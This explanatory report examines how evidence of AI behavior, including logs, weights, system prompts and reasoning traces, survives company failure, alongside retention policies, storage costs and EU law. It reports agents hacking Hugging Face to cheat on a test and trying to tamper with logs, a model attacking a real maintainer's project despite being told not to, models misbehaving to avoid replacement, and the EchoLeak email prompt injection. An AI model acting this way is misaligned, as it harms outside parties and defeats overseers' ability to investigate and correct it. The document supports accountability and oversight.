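# Preserving evidence about AI system behavior when AI companies fail, are acquired or shut down

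## What counts as evidence of an AI system's behavior, and why it may be needed years later

Evidence of an AI system's behavior includes the text it was trained on, records of how its developer adjusted and tested it, the standing instructions the developer wrote for it, and some of what users typed and the system's replies. Anyone who later wants to know what the system did, or why, has to work from this evidence, and the developer usually holds nearly all of it. This arrangement works tolerably while the developer is in business and willing to look, but much less well once the developer has gone. The problem is no longer hypothetical, since the company behind Character.AI, a service on which people chat with AI characters, entered bankruptcy in October 2026.

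A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model continues text in the way its developer wants. The model receives more text than the user typed. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, usually come first, and the surrounding software may add search results, files or remembered facts about the user. An agent is a model that can also act, because this software lets it call tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Many recent models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer or act.

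### The kinds of record

A record is any stored trace of how a system was built or what it did. The main kinds are these:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Weights, and checkpoints (copies saved during training) | How does the model respond to inputs nobody tried at the time? When in training did a behavior appear? |
| Training data and provenance records (where the data came from and under what permission) | Did the model pick this up from its training text? Whose work or personal details went in? |
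| Training settings (methods, reward signals, order of stages) | Did the developer's procedure reward the behavior? |
| Evaluation results | What could the developer have known before release? |
| System prompts, with dates | What had the developer instructed the model to do? |
| Inference logs (inputs and outputs, with time, model version and settings) | What exactly did the user write, and what came back? |
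| Logs of agents' tool use | What did the agent do outside the conversation, to which system and under whose account? |
| Reasoning traces | What grounds did the model write down before it acted? |
| Monitoring alerts | Did automatic checks flag the behavior, and when? |
| Incident reports | What did the company conclude, and what did it change? |
| Staff messages | Who knew of the risk, and what did they decide? |

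No single type of record is enough to explain an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes, and sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from the training, the system prompt or the surrounding software. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information in front of the agent at the time. Cognitive errors are observable failures in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, and the term doesn't assume a human-like mind. According to the paper, user prompts are relevant only to contextual factors, and change logs only to system factors. Reasoning traces, the model's outputs and metadata such as timestamps are relevant to all three groups.

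### From record to evidence

A chat log on a former employee's laptop is a record, and it becomes evidence when someone can show where it came from, in what context it was created, that nothing relevant is missing, and that nobody has altered it. A record can meet some of these conditions and fail others.

The origin of an action is harder to establish for agents than for chatbots, because an agent acts through accounts and access tokens that may belong to the user, the developer or someone else. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that investigators need the identity behind each tool call to tell an agent that had too many permissions from one that got around its restrictions.

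In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a disclosure based on incomplete evidence. The company had scanned roughly 141,000 test transcripts and reported three incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems. The report was a fair account of those transcripts, but Anthropic explained in a follow-up assessment that September that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident.

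The AI system under investigation can itself threaten the integrity of the evidence. In July 2026, agents running inside OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that agents also tried to tamper with logs.

Logs often leave out context. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that operates a browser. Its logs consist of screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

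### One harmful reply, three years on

Suppose a chatbot told a user with a heart condition that it was safe to stop taking a prescribed drug, and three years later the family wants to know why it gave that advice.

Investigators first need the inference log, the record of what the model received and how it replied. A screenshot may prove that a reply appeared on screen, but it rarely contains the whole conversation, and it leaves out the model version and anything the software added behind the scenes. Without the log, nobody can establish what the model was responding to. The log also needs to include the model version, because otherwise investigators could later test the wrong model.

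Investigators also need the system prompt in use that day. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising a claim about "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in the system prompt. An investigator who had only the conversations could easily have blamed the model's training. In the heart patient's case, too, an investigator without the dated prompt would struggle to tell whether the behavior came from a developer's instruction or a tendency of the model.

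A chatbot normally picks its words partly at random, so a logged reply is one of many it could have given, and the log doesn't show how likely that reply was. An investigator who has the model's weights and settings can estimate this by running the same conversation a thousand times and counting how often the dangerous advice appears. If it appears 600 times, the model had a serious defect. If it appears once, the failure was rare, though at that rate a million people asking would still get about a thousand such replies. Without the weights, the investigator can only estimate the rate by searching other users' logs for similar conversations, if anyone kept them.

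Finding out where the tendency came from requires training data, settings and change logs, because outward behavior reveals little about its cause. In April 2025, for example, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it excessively flattering. Even with every record, OpenAI offered only a hypothesis that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem. An outsider without the change logs would not have known which changes to investigate.

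If the model wrote a reasoning trace, it may show whether the model overlooked the heart condition or mentioned it and went on. Such a trace does not always reflect the computation that produced the answer, so it can guide an investigation but is not conclusive. Even a perfect technical reconstruction would not show whether the company knew about the problem. To establish that, the family needs the evaluation results, monitoring alerts and staff messages. Without these records, a court may learn exactly how the model produced the reply but be unable to decide whether anyone was careless.

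### What investigators ask for

Before the incidents, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed activity logs as a way to trace harm to its source. It observed that both the company deploying an agent and the provider of a tool it uses could keep them. Tool providers' logs matter a good deal here because they do not depend on the AI company's survival.

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers store, by default, the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, including filters and the code that connects the model to its tools. For each new version, developers would log changes to the data, the feedback, the learning methods and the software. They would also record the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. Serious cases may call for re-running the incident, which requires the same model version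 in the same software environment.

EchoLeak, one of their cases, shows why the records on these lists matter. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories describe what happened, but they do not establish whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from the user or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. These faults require different fixes, and the records that would distinguish them (the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning trace) are not public.

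Keeping complete logs raises privacy concerns because they contain people's secrets. The paper proposes a default retention period that the developer extends when an incident needs more study. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, and the paper acknowledges that a fuller investigation may be impossible in those cases. The proposal also depends on someone noticing the incident before the default period ends.

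After the Hugging Face hack, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, said it wants independent researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar episodes (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Ideally, they could also retrain a model with parts of the data removed to see whether the behavior goes away. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. In this case, however, outside researchers worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, covering events between June 26 and July 13 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

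The model mainly responsible for that hack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so a preservation rule limited to public products would not have covered it. Hugging Face, the victim, also held some of the evidence. Its own forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models had carried out the hack.

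### What replaying an incident can establish

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing models from several companies on a hacking exercise with internet access switched on. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, reports that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 with the company's model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst, the model tried to attack a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise.

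AISI had the full transcript, including reasoning in which the model described the maintainer as a simulated character. If that reasoning is taken at face value, the model mistook a real person for a simulated one, and clearer information would have prevented the mistake. The transcript alone cannot confirm this, because it contains only what the model did with the information it had. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI could not yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

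In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model back into the situation. They cut the saved transcript just before a key action and condensed it into the kind of summary a long-running agent uses when its history grows too long. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona", with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue offline for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the tools' responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification.

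After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it did so anyway in 3 of 25 runs. Mistaken identity therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and rereading the transcript could not have shown that. Several other models put in the same situation also attacked, while saying when asked that doing so would harm someone.

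Anthropic also corrected itself on the same point. In July it had concluded from the models' reasoning traces that its own incidents happened largely because the models believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that conclusion after further analysis, including replays. In one experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from an incident separately, and the copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged signs that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic needed both the stored outputs and a working copy of the model to make this comparison.

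Replays are limited because their results depend on the wording of the edits. In Anthropic's replay, one unambiguous line stating that the target was live on the public internet stopped the original line of attack every time, a milder result than AISI's. Models may also recognize a reconstruction as artificial, and Järviniemi and colleagues left one out of their main replay results for that reason. They call reasoning traces crucial to understanding the incident at all, but admit they cannot verify them. They suspect that training favored finishing the task over weighing the evidence, but they had no training records to check this. Anthropic, which had such records, searched models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause.

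AISI published its results less than three months after the incident. Mythos 5 was still running, and Anthropic cooperated. Without the weights, the inquiry would have stopped roughly where it stood in August. Even with the weights, it is difficult to run an old model exactly as it ran before.

### Why the need comes late

People often discover incidents long after they happen. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026 and was discovered in August only because the company still had the transcripts. If it had kept them for only 30 days, the default that Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 for its users' inputs and outputs, they would have been gone by August. AISI also reviewed about 40,000 old test transcripts after its incident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

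Those delays are short because the harm was a break-in, and victims of break-ins complain. Harm from bad medical advice, or from years of emotional dependence on a chatbot, may take much longer to appear, and it may be longer still before anyone connects it with the product. Lawsuits start after that and can run for years. By then, the staff who remember what happened will have left, so their written records will matter more.

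Tools for reading old records also improve. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million and a Claude model reviewed those, far more than any team of people could have read. Its investigators also used experimental software that turns a model's internal activity into written explanations. For now, they trust it less than plain reading. The software requires the model itself, so even a future version will be useless if the weights have been erased. Historians will also have questions about the first widely used AI systems, probably including some that nobody today would think to keep records for.

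Four events put the evidence at risk in the meantime:

- **Failure.** The company runs out of money, its staff leave, and nobody pays for storage. What remains goes to people whose job is to repay creditors.
- **Acquisition.** A buyer may take the records, leave some behind, or merge them into its own systems until nobody can tell which model produced what.
- **Product shutdown.** The company lives on but retires a model or a service, and loses its everyday reason to keep the weights and the software that ran them.
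- **Deletion.** The company erases data on a routine schedule, at a user's request, or because a regulator or court orders it to.

The first three attract attention when they happen. Routine deletion seldom does, and it goes on at healthy companies every day.

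## What AI companies keep, what they delete and what storage would cost

How much AI companies keep after routine deletion depends mostly on how a person accessed the model. Companies usually save chats from their own apps, but they may keep no record when another business's product uses the same model through the API, the interface for software developers.

### Chats, API traffic and flagged conversations

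Anthropic sets out its rules for consumers in *How long do you store my data?*, and its rules for businesses in *How long do you store my organization's data?* and the newer *API and data retention*. OpenAI publishes a list of periods for its API, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* covers its chatbot. In late 2026 their defaults were these:

| Record | Default period | Exceptions and options |
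|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training |
| Gemini consumer chat | 18 months | Users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit; 72 hours if they turn off the "Keep Activity" setting |
| Claude API traffic | Nothing, or up to 30 days | 30 days is compulsory for the most capable models |
| OpenAI API traffic | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
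| Claude conversation flagged for abuse | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years for the scores that the automatic checks gave it |
| Gemini chat that a human reviewer has read | Up to 3 years | Survives deletion by the user |
| Sessions of agents that Anthropic or OpenAI hosts | Until the customer deletes them | Anthropic's customers can host the agents and keep the transcripts themselves |

Anthropic's two business documents differ slightly on how long the company keeps text. In the older one, the company commits to deleting API text within 30 days. In the newer one, it says it does not keep conversation text by default, except for its most capable models. An investigator should expect the text to be available for a month at most.

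As of 2025, OpenAI's practice for ordinary ChatGPT accounts was close to Anthropic's. It kept a chat until the user deleted it, then erased it within 30 days. In business products that save conversations, the customer's administrators have much of the control. ConductAtlas, a public tracker of company policies, describes such controls for ChatGPT Enterprise in *Data Retention and Conversation Storage Practices* and quotes Google describing similar ones for Gemini in workplace accounts. When a business customer leaves Mistral, a French developer, the company keeps the customer's exportable data for 30 days after the handover period ends or the customer gives notice, whichever comes first.

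In the earlier example, the heart patient's family starts asking questions three years later. On Claude's consumer app, the chat would still exist unless someone had deleted it. On Gemini, Google would have deleted it after 18 months by default. A copy might survive if a human reviewer had read the chat, but Google disconnects those copies from the user's account, so the family might not be able to find it. If the patient had used a health app built on an API, probably only the app's maker could still have the conversation.

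The longer periods for flagged conversations would not help this family much, because automatic checks flag violations of the company's usage rules, and asking about a prescription breaks none. The extra retention therefore favors evidence of users' misconduct over evidence of the model's mistakes. Anthropic may also keep the scores five years longer than the text, so it could have a record that its software flagged a conversation but no way to check whether the flag was right. A thumbs-down from the patient would have helped more, since Anthropic keeps the data associated with user feedback for five years.

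These rules set no separate retention period for reasoning traces. Google lists "model thinking steps" among the data it collects from Gemini, so it presumably keeps them as long as the rest of the chat. Anthropic lets customers with zero-retention contracts use its models' thinking feature, and in those cases it keeps neither the trace nor the reply.

Agents tend to leave more records. A hosted agent needs a stored history to continue its work, so its transcripts are kept until the customer deletes them. When business users run tools such as Claude Code on their own machines, Anthropic stores the session transcripts for six years unless the customer sets a different period. Transcripts of sessions that run in the cloud have no default retention period.

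### Zero-retention contracts

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the reply after answering a request, with some exceptions. Anthropic may still hold flagged content for up to two years, and OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Both companies must also keep data when the law requires it, even under such a contract.

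In June 2026, Anthropic tried to restrict the practice by requiring 30 days of retention for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, then its most capable models. It explained in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through, and a filter that reads each request alone and then discards it will miss the pattern.

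Customers objected. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms found they could not adopt them. In August, OpenAI announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would keep offering zero-retention contracts. By early September, Anthropic had largely conceded. It promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, until a replacement system was ready, although its documentation still lists 30 days as the rule for these models.

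With that replacement, which the company presented in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can store the logs themselves, in their own cloud accounts and under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends its alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. OpenAI's version is similar, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of each alert.

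Logs in a customer's account would survive the AI company's bankruptcy because the company never had them. But they would be scattered across many businesses, each with its own deletion schedule once the monitoring window has passed, and would be hard to combine after an incident that affected hundreds of customers. OpenAI is also developing an option in which it stores the content and the customer holds the encryption keys. If the customer lost those keys or went out of business, the files might survive but be unreadable.

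### Logs of agents inside the labs

These retention periods all apply to customer data. The labs also use agents for their own research and engineering, and the model behind the Hugging Face hack was an internal prototype. No lab appears to have published how long it keeps logs from its internal agents.

A few documents give some idea of what AI companies keep. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched for further break-ins. They included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many other evaluations, training environments and the logs of subagents (agents started by another agent). Anthropic's first scan missed some transcripts, which it found only while assembling material to share with METR.

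METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot study, conducted with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of the risks from AI companies' internal agents. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors such agents, partly by blocking actions and partly by reviewing their activity afterwards. Such a review requires some kind of log, and the company decides how long to keep it unless a law sets a minimum.

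### What happens to retired models

Companies retire models because running them is expensive. A publicly available model occupies specialized computers around the clock, and Anthropic reports that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A company that retires a model can switch it off and keep the weights.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on November 4, 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models deployed for significant internal use from then on, for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to preserve the transcripts with the company's analysis of the deployment. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026,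 was the first model to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Anthropic's stated reasons were users' attachment to particular models, research on past models, tests in which models misbehaved to avoid replacement, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. They did not include accident investigation, which may explain the promise's scope. Anthropic does not mention keeping checkpoints from the middle of training, prototypes that were little used internally, training data, old system prompts or the software that ran the model. Without the last three, investigators can learn less from the weights.

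Anthropic restated the commitment in January 2026 in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. The new wording makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights. Anthropic added that it would "try to find a way" to preserve the weights even if the company ceased to exist.

The addition matters because the original promise, which lasts only for the company's lifetime, ends just when an investigator would need it. The promise works while the company can pay for storage and make its own decisions. In a bankruptcy, whoever runs the company has to put the creditors first, and may sell the weights or stop paying to store them. Once the company no longer exists, the promise ends without anyone having broken it. An acquisition would be less clear, since one could argue either that the company's lifetime had ended or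 that the buyer had inherited the duty. Anthropic did not name a successor, set money aside or give an outsider the right to enforce the commitment in either statement, as a deposit of the weights with a third party might.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the steps went beyond anything he had seen from other labs. OpenAI shut down its Videos API in September 2026. Its documentation gives customers 48 hours to download their videos, followed by 30 days of storage for abuse monitoring, but these retention periods don't indicate what happens to the model. Developers that publish their weights hardly need to promise to preserve them, because anyone can keep a copy, although the published version may differ from the one used in the developer's own app.

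### Copies in other hands

Customers often have the fullest record of what an agent did. When Claude operates a computer through Anthropic's API, the screenshots and files stay on the customer's systems, and the websites it visits may also log its requests. Customers tend to lack the full reasoning trace, however, because providers often show them only a summary.

Cloud hosts hold some of the rest. If a business uses one of Anthropic's most capable models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's agent platform, the 30 days of text stay with Amazon or Google, but Anthropic handles the text if the business uses Claude Platform on AWS. An investigator therefore has to know which product the customer bought before asking anyone to preserve the text. A host that runs a model also needs a working copy of the model's weights, though the host's contract presumably limits what it may do with them.

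Outside evaluators see material that customers don't, but they may not be able to keep or publish it. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It received a version with five passages that are not in the public one, the draft of an internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the report's internal version. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and made no redactions. Outside readers can check the review only against the public version of the report.

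On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was expanding METR's access by giving six METR staff nearly the same use of its internal systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). This gives METR access to the systems but not custody of what they hold, so if Anthropic collapsed, the six would presumably lose their accounts along with everyone else.

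The first report from a high-access assessment shows the same limit. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so a later investigator would know roughly what to ask for, but could get it only if somebody had kept it.

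### The storage bill

Text takes up very little space. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the cost of keeping them follows from two formulas:

- Bytes = tokens × bytes per token ÷ compression ratio
- Cost = terabytes × monthly price per terabyte × months

English text takes up about four bytes per token, and ordinary compression shrinks it to roughly a third of that size. In recent years, the large cloud companies have charged about $1 per terabyte per month for their cheapest archives, where retrieving a file can take hours.

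Anthropic's 481 million transcripts are a real volume from 2026, but the company did not give their average length. If they averaged 50,000 tokens each, they would contain about 24 trillion tokens and take up 96 terabytes, or 32 after compression. Storing one copy for ten years would cost about $3,850. If the transcripts were ten times as long, it would cost about $38,500.

Suppose a very large provider handles a quadrillion tokens a month, a round number for illustration and not any company's reported figure. A year of its traffic would fill 48,000 terabytes, or 16,000 after compression, and storing the compressed data for ten years would cost about $1.9 million. The cost would rise in proportion to traffic. Real logs might compress better than this, because an agent's software often resends the entire history to the model at every step, so the token count includes the same text many times.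 Images would add to the total, since one half-megabyte screenshot takes up as much room as 375,000 tokens of compressed text.

Weights cost even less to store. A model with two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes and costs $480 to store for ten years. Storing a hundred checkpoints of that size would cost $48,000, or several times more if they included the extra data needed to resume training.

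These sums exclude retrieval fees, backup copies and the staff needed to secure the archive, search it on request and carry out deletion requests. The staff may well cost more than the storage. For weights and internal transcripts, though, the total would still be small compared with the cost of running a large AI company, and Anthropic called its preservation promise "low-cost".

Anthropic retreated from 30-day retention in 2026 because customers did not want it to hold their text, not because of storage costs. Under the new system, customers who choose to store the logs themselves will pay for the storage. The larger obstacles to retention are privacy, security and legal exposure. Thieves can steal whatever a company keeps, and plaintiffs can demand it, even if storage gets cheaper.

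## Laws that require AI records to be kept

A company worried about data theft or lawsuits has a reason to delete its records early, and several laws limit how early it can do so. The most detailed is the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that also binds foreign companies selling AI in the EU. Its record-keeping rules are mainly meant to let regulators check whether a company followed the law, so they require companies to keep documents about a system for much longer than logs of what the system did.

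### High-risk systems in the EU

The act's strictest record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Annex III covers sensitive uses. *Drucksache 21/4594* (Deutscher Bundestag), the German government's bill to implement the act, lists these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, work and education, essential public services, policing, migration and the courts. It also mentions credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance.

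A general chatbot normally belongs to neither group. Classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose, which the act defines by what the company states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A user's question about heart pills therefore does not make a chatbot a medical device.

For systems that qualify, Article 18 requires the provider (the company that markets the system under its own name) to keep certain documents for ten years. The current text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*, covers the technical documentation, quality management records, any decisions by outside assessors, and the provider's declaration that the system complies. The technical documentation describes the system's design, training data and testing, and includes signed and dated test reports.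 It does not have to include the weights or the training data itself.

The ten years run from the date the system goes on the market, which the act defines as the first time anyone makes it available in the EU. The duty to keep the original file could therefore end while the system is still on sale, unless a later version counts as a new system. EU medical-device law avoids this problem by counting from the date the last device is sold.

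Logs can be deleted much sooner. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system. Other laws, particularly data-protection law, can change the six-month minimum.

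Article 12 requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, which need not include every prompt and reply. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result.

Each party is responsible only for the logs it controls, so a zero-retention contract makes the customer responsible for keeping them. If a bank scores loan applicants with a model whose developer stores nothing, the bank has to keep the logs. This helps if the developer fails, but the bank may delete the logs after six months, which is often too soon. Anthropic did not discover its January 2026 break-in until August, when a company that kept logs for only six months could already have deleted the transcript.

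National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules, can demand these documents and logs. Agencies that protect fundamental rights can get access through these authorities. The public has no right to see the records, and the act requires the authorities to keep them confidential. A person harmed by a high-risk system can complain to an authority, but Article 18 gives them no right to see the documents. A court may still order disclosure in a product-liability case.

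None of the high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The wording of Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 is unchanged, but they now apply from December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I.

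The delay has a lasting effect because systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in 2026 and then left unchanged might never come under the ten-year rule. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

The regulation published in the Official Journal of the European Union also loosened the duties in three other ways:

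- Companies somewhat above the size limit for small and medium-sized firms may now fill in a simplified form instead of writing full technical documentation. The original act already gave smaller firms, including start-ups, this option. Start-ups are probably the likeliest to fail, so the thinnest files may be the ones that an outsider most needs.
- Machinery moved to a part of Annex I where the record-keeping articles do not apply directly.
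- For other products in Annex I, the European Commission can limit several duties where a product's own safety law protects people equally well. The affected range includes Articles 12, 18 and 19. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify the cases, so the final retention rules for AI in medical devices, for example, are still open.

### General-purpose models

The models behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT come under separate rules for "general-purpose" models. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus did not defer them, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026).

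Article 53 requires the provider to document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found (European Commission, *Article 53*). The provider must give this documentation on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, the origin of the data and the computing power used. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must give more detail on evaluations and adversarial testing. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content, the only one of these documents available to the public.

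In the heart patient's case, the file might show whether the developer had tested the model on medical questions and how well it performed. It would not contain the conversation, that day's system prompt or any staff messages. The developer might not have a file if it had released the model under a free license and made the weights and architecture public, because the act exempts such models from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk.

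Article 53 requires providers to keep the documentation up to date but sets no retention period, and an up-to-date file need not show what it contained when a harm occurred two years earlier. Companies that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that the Commission published in July 2025, promise to keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. For models with systemic risk, they also promise to keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

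A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Article 54 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires this representative to keep a copy of the Annex XI documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The AI Office can address the representative instead of the provider, and the representative must supply the documents that show compliance. In a lawyer's guide to the role, Friedl (2025) points out that checking a provider's compliance can require access to many kinds of internal documents, though the representative has to keep only the technical file.

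Article 54 of the EU AI Act is the only EU rule designed to place a copy of a general-purpose model's documentation outside the developer, with its EU representative. In principle, the copy could survive in the EU if an American developer collapsed. But the representative may be the developer's own subsidiary and collapse too, and a bankrupt developer may stop paying an independent representative. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must end its mandate and inform the AI Office, and Article 54 does not specify what then happens to the copy. European developers such as Mistral need no representative, so their documentation may exist only in-house.

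A larger omission is that the act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The internal model behind the Hugging Face hack therefore probably would not have needed a file under Article 53.

### What happens when the provider goes bankrupt

Article 18(2) is the act's only clause on companies that fail or close. It requires each member state to set the conditions under which documents remain available to the authorities if a provider or representative established there goes bankrupt or ceases its activity before the ten-year retention period ends. The clause doesn't specify who should hold the documents, who should pay, or how quickly they should be transferred. One country could choose a public archive, while another could leave the matter to whoever winds up the company.

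The EU had already used this approach for medical devices. Its 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the last device goes on the market, or fifteen for implants. If a manufacturer goes bankrupt or closes, member states must require that the documentation stay available for the rest of that period. This clause is slightly firmer than the one in the AI Act, which requires states to determine the conditions for preservation. Neither clause creates an archive or a fund.

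Section 18 of Germany's July 2026 law implementing the AI Act (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026) covers providers that stop doing business. Their duty to keep documentation under Article 18 of the AI Act passes to the person responsible for liquidating or dissolving the company. The same applies when a representative established in Germany closes.

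The sentence gives an authority that wants the file someone to ask, but that person may lack the means to keep it. It sets aside no money for storage and does not require the liquidator to tell the authority where the documents are. It also does not explain what should happen once the liquidation is finished and the liquidator has left, perhaps with eight of the ten years still to run. German company law handles this better for the ordinary books of a limited company, which a shareholder or a third party has to keep for ten years after the liquidation ends.

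The German clause also has a narrower trigger, since it mentions only the end of business activity, while Article 18(2) of the EU law also mentions bankruptcy. This may not matter much, because a bankrupt company that keeps trading is still the provider and still has the duty. Once it stops trading, the insolvency administrator would presumably count as the person responsible, although the German law does not mention administrators.

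Enforcement is less certain. The German law lists offenses that carry fines of up to €50,000, including failing to give an authority documents it has requested under the AI Act, but it does not list a breach of section 18. The AI Act's much larger fines apply to providers and other companies in the supply chain, and a court would have to decide whether a liquidator who threw the documents away fits any of those descriptions. If the provider was American and had only a representative in Germany, a US bankruptcy trustee might not regard the German rule as binding.

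Section 18 took effect on July 29, 2026, but the duty it passes on does not start until December 2027. If a German AI company closes before then, this rule will not require its liquidator to keep anything. After that, the rule will cover only the documents in Article 18, not logs, general-purpose model files or weights.

### Orders to stop deleting

The Digital Omnibus also added Article 75a, which lets the AI Office order a company to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary to assess compliance with the act. Such an order could cover inference logs, old system prompts and staff messages. It works much like a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting records that may matter to a legal case, except that it comes from a regulator.

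The power covers AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It also covers AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Some uses are exempt, including AI in products under Annex I. A national authority would usually oversee a health app built on another company's model. The Office has separate powers to request documents about the models themselves and to evaluate them.

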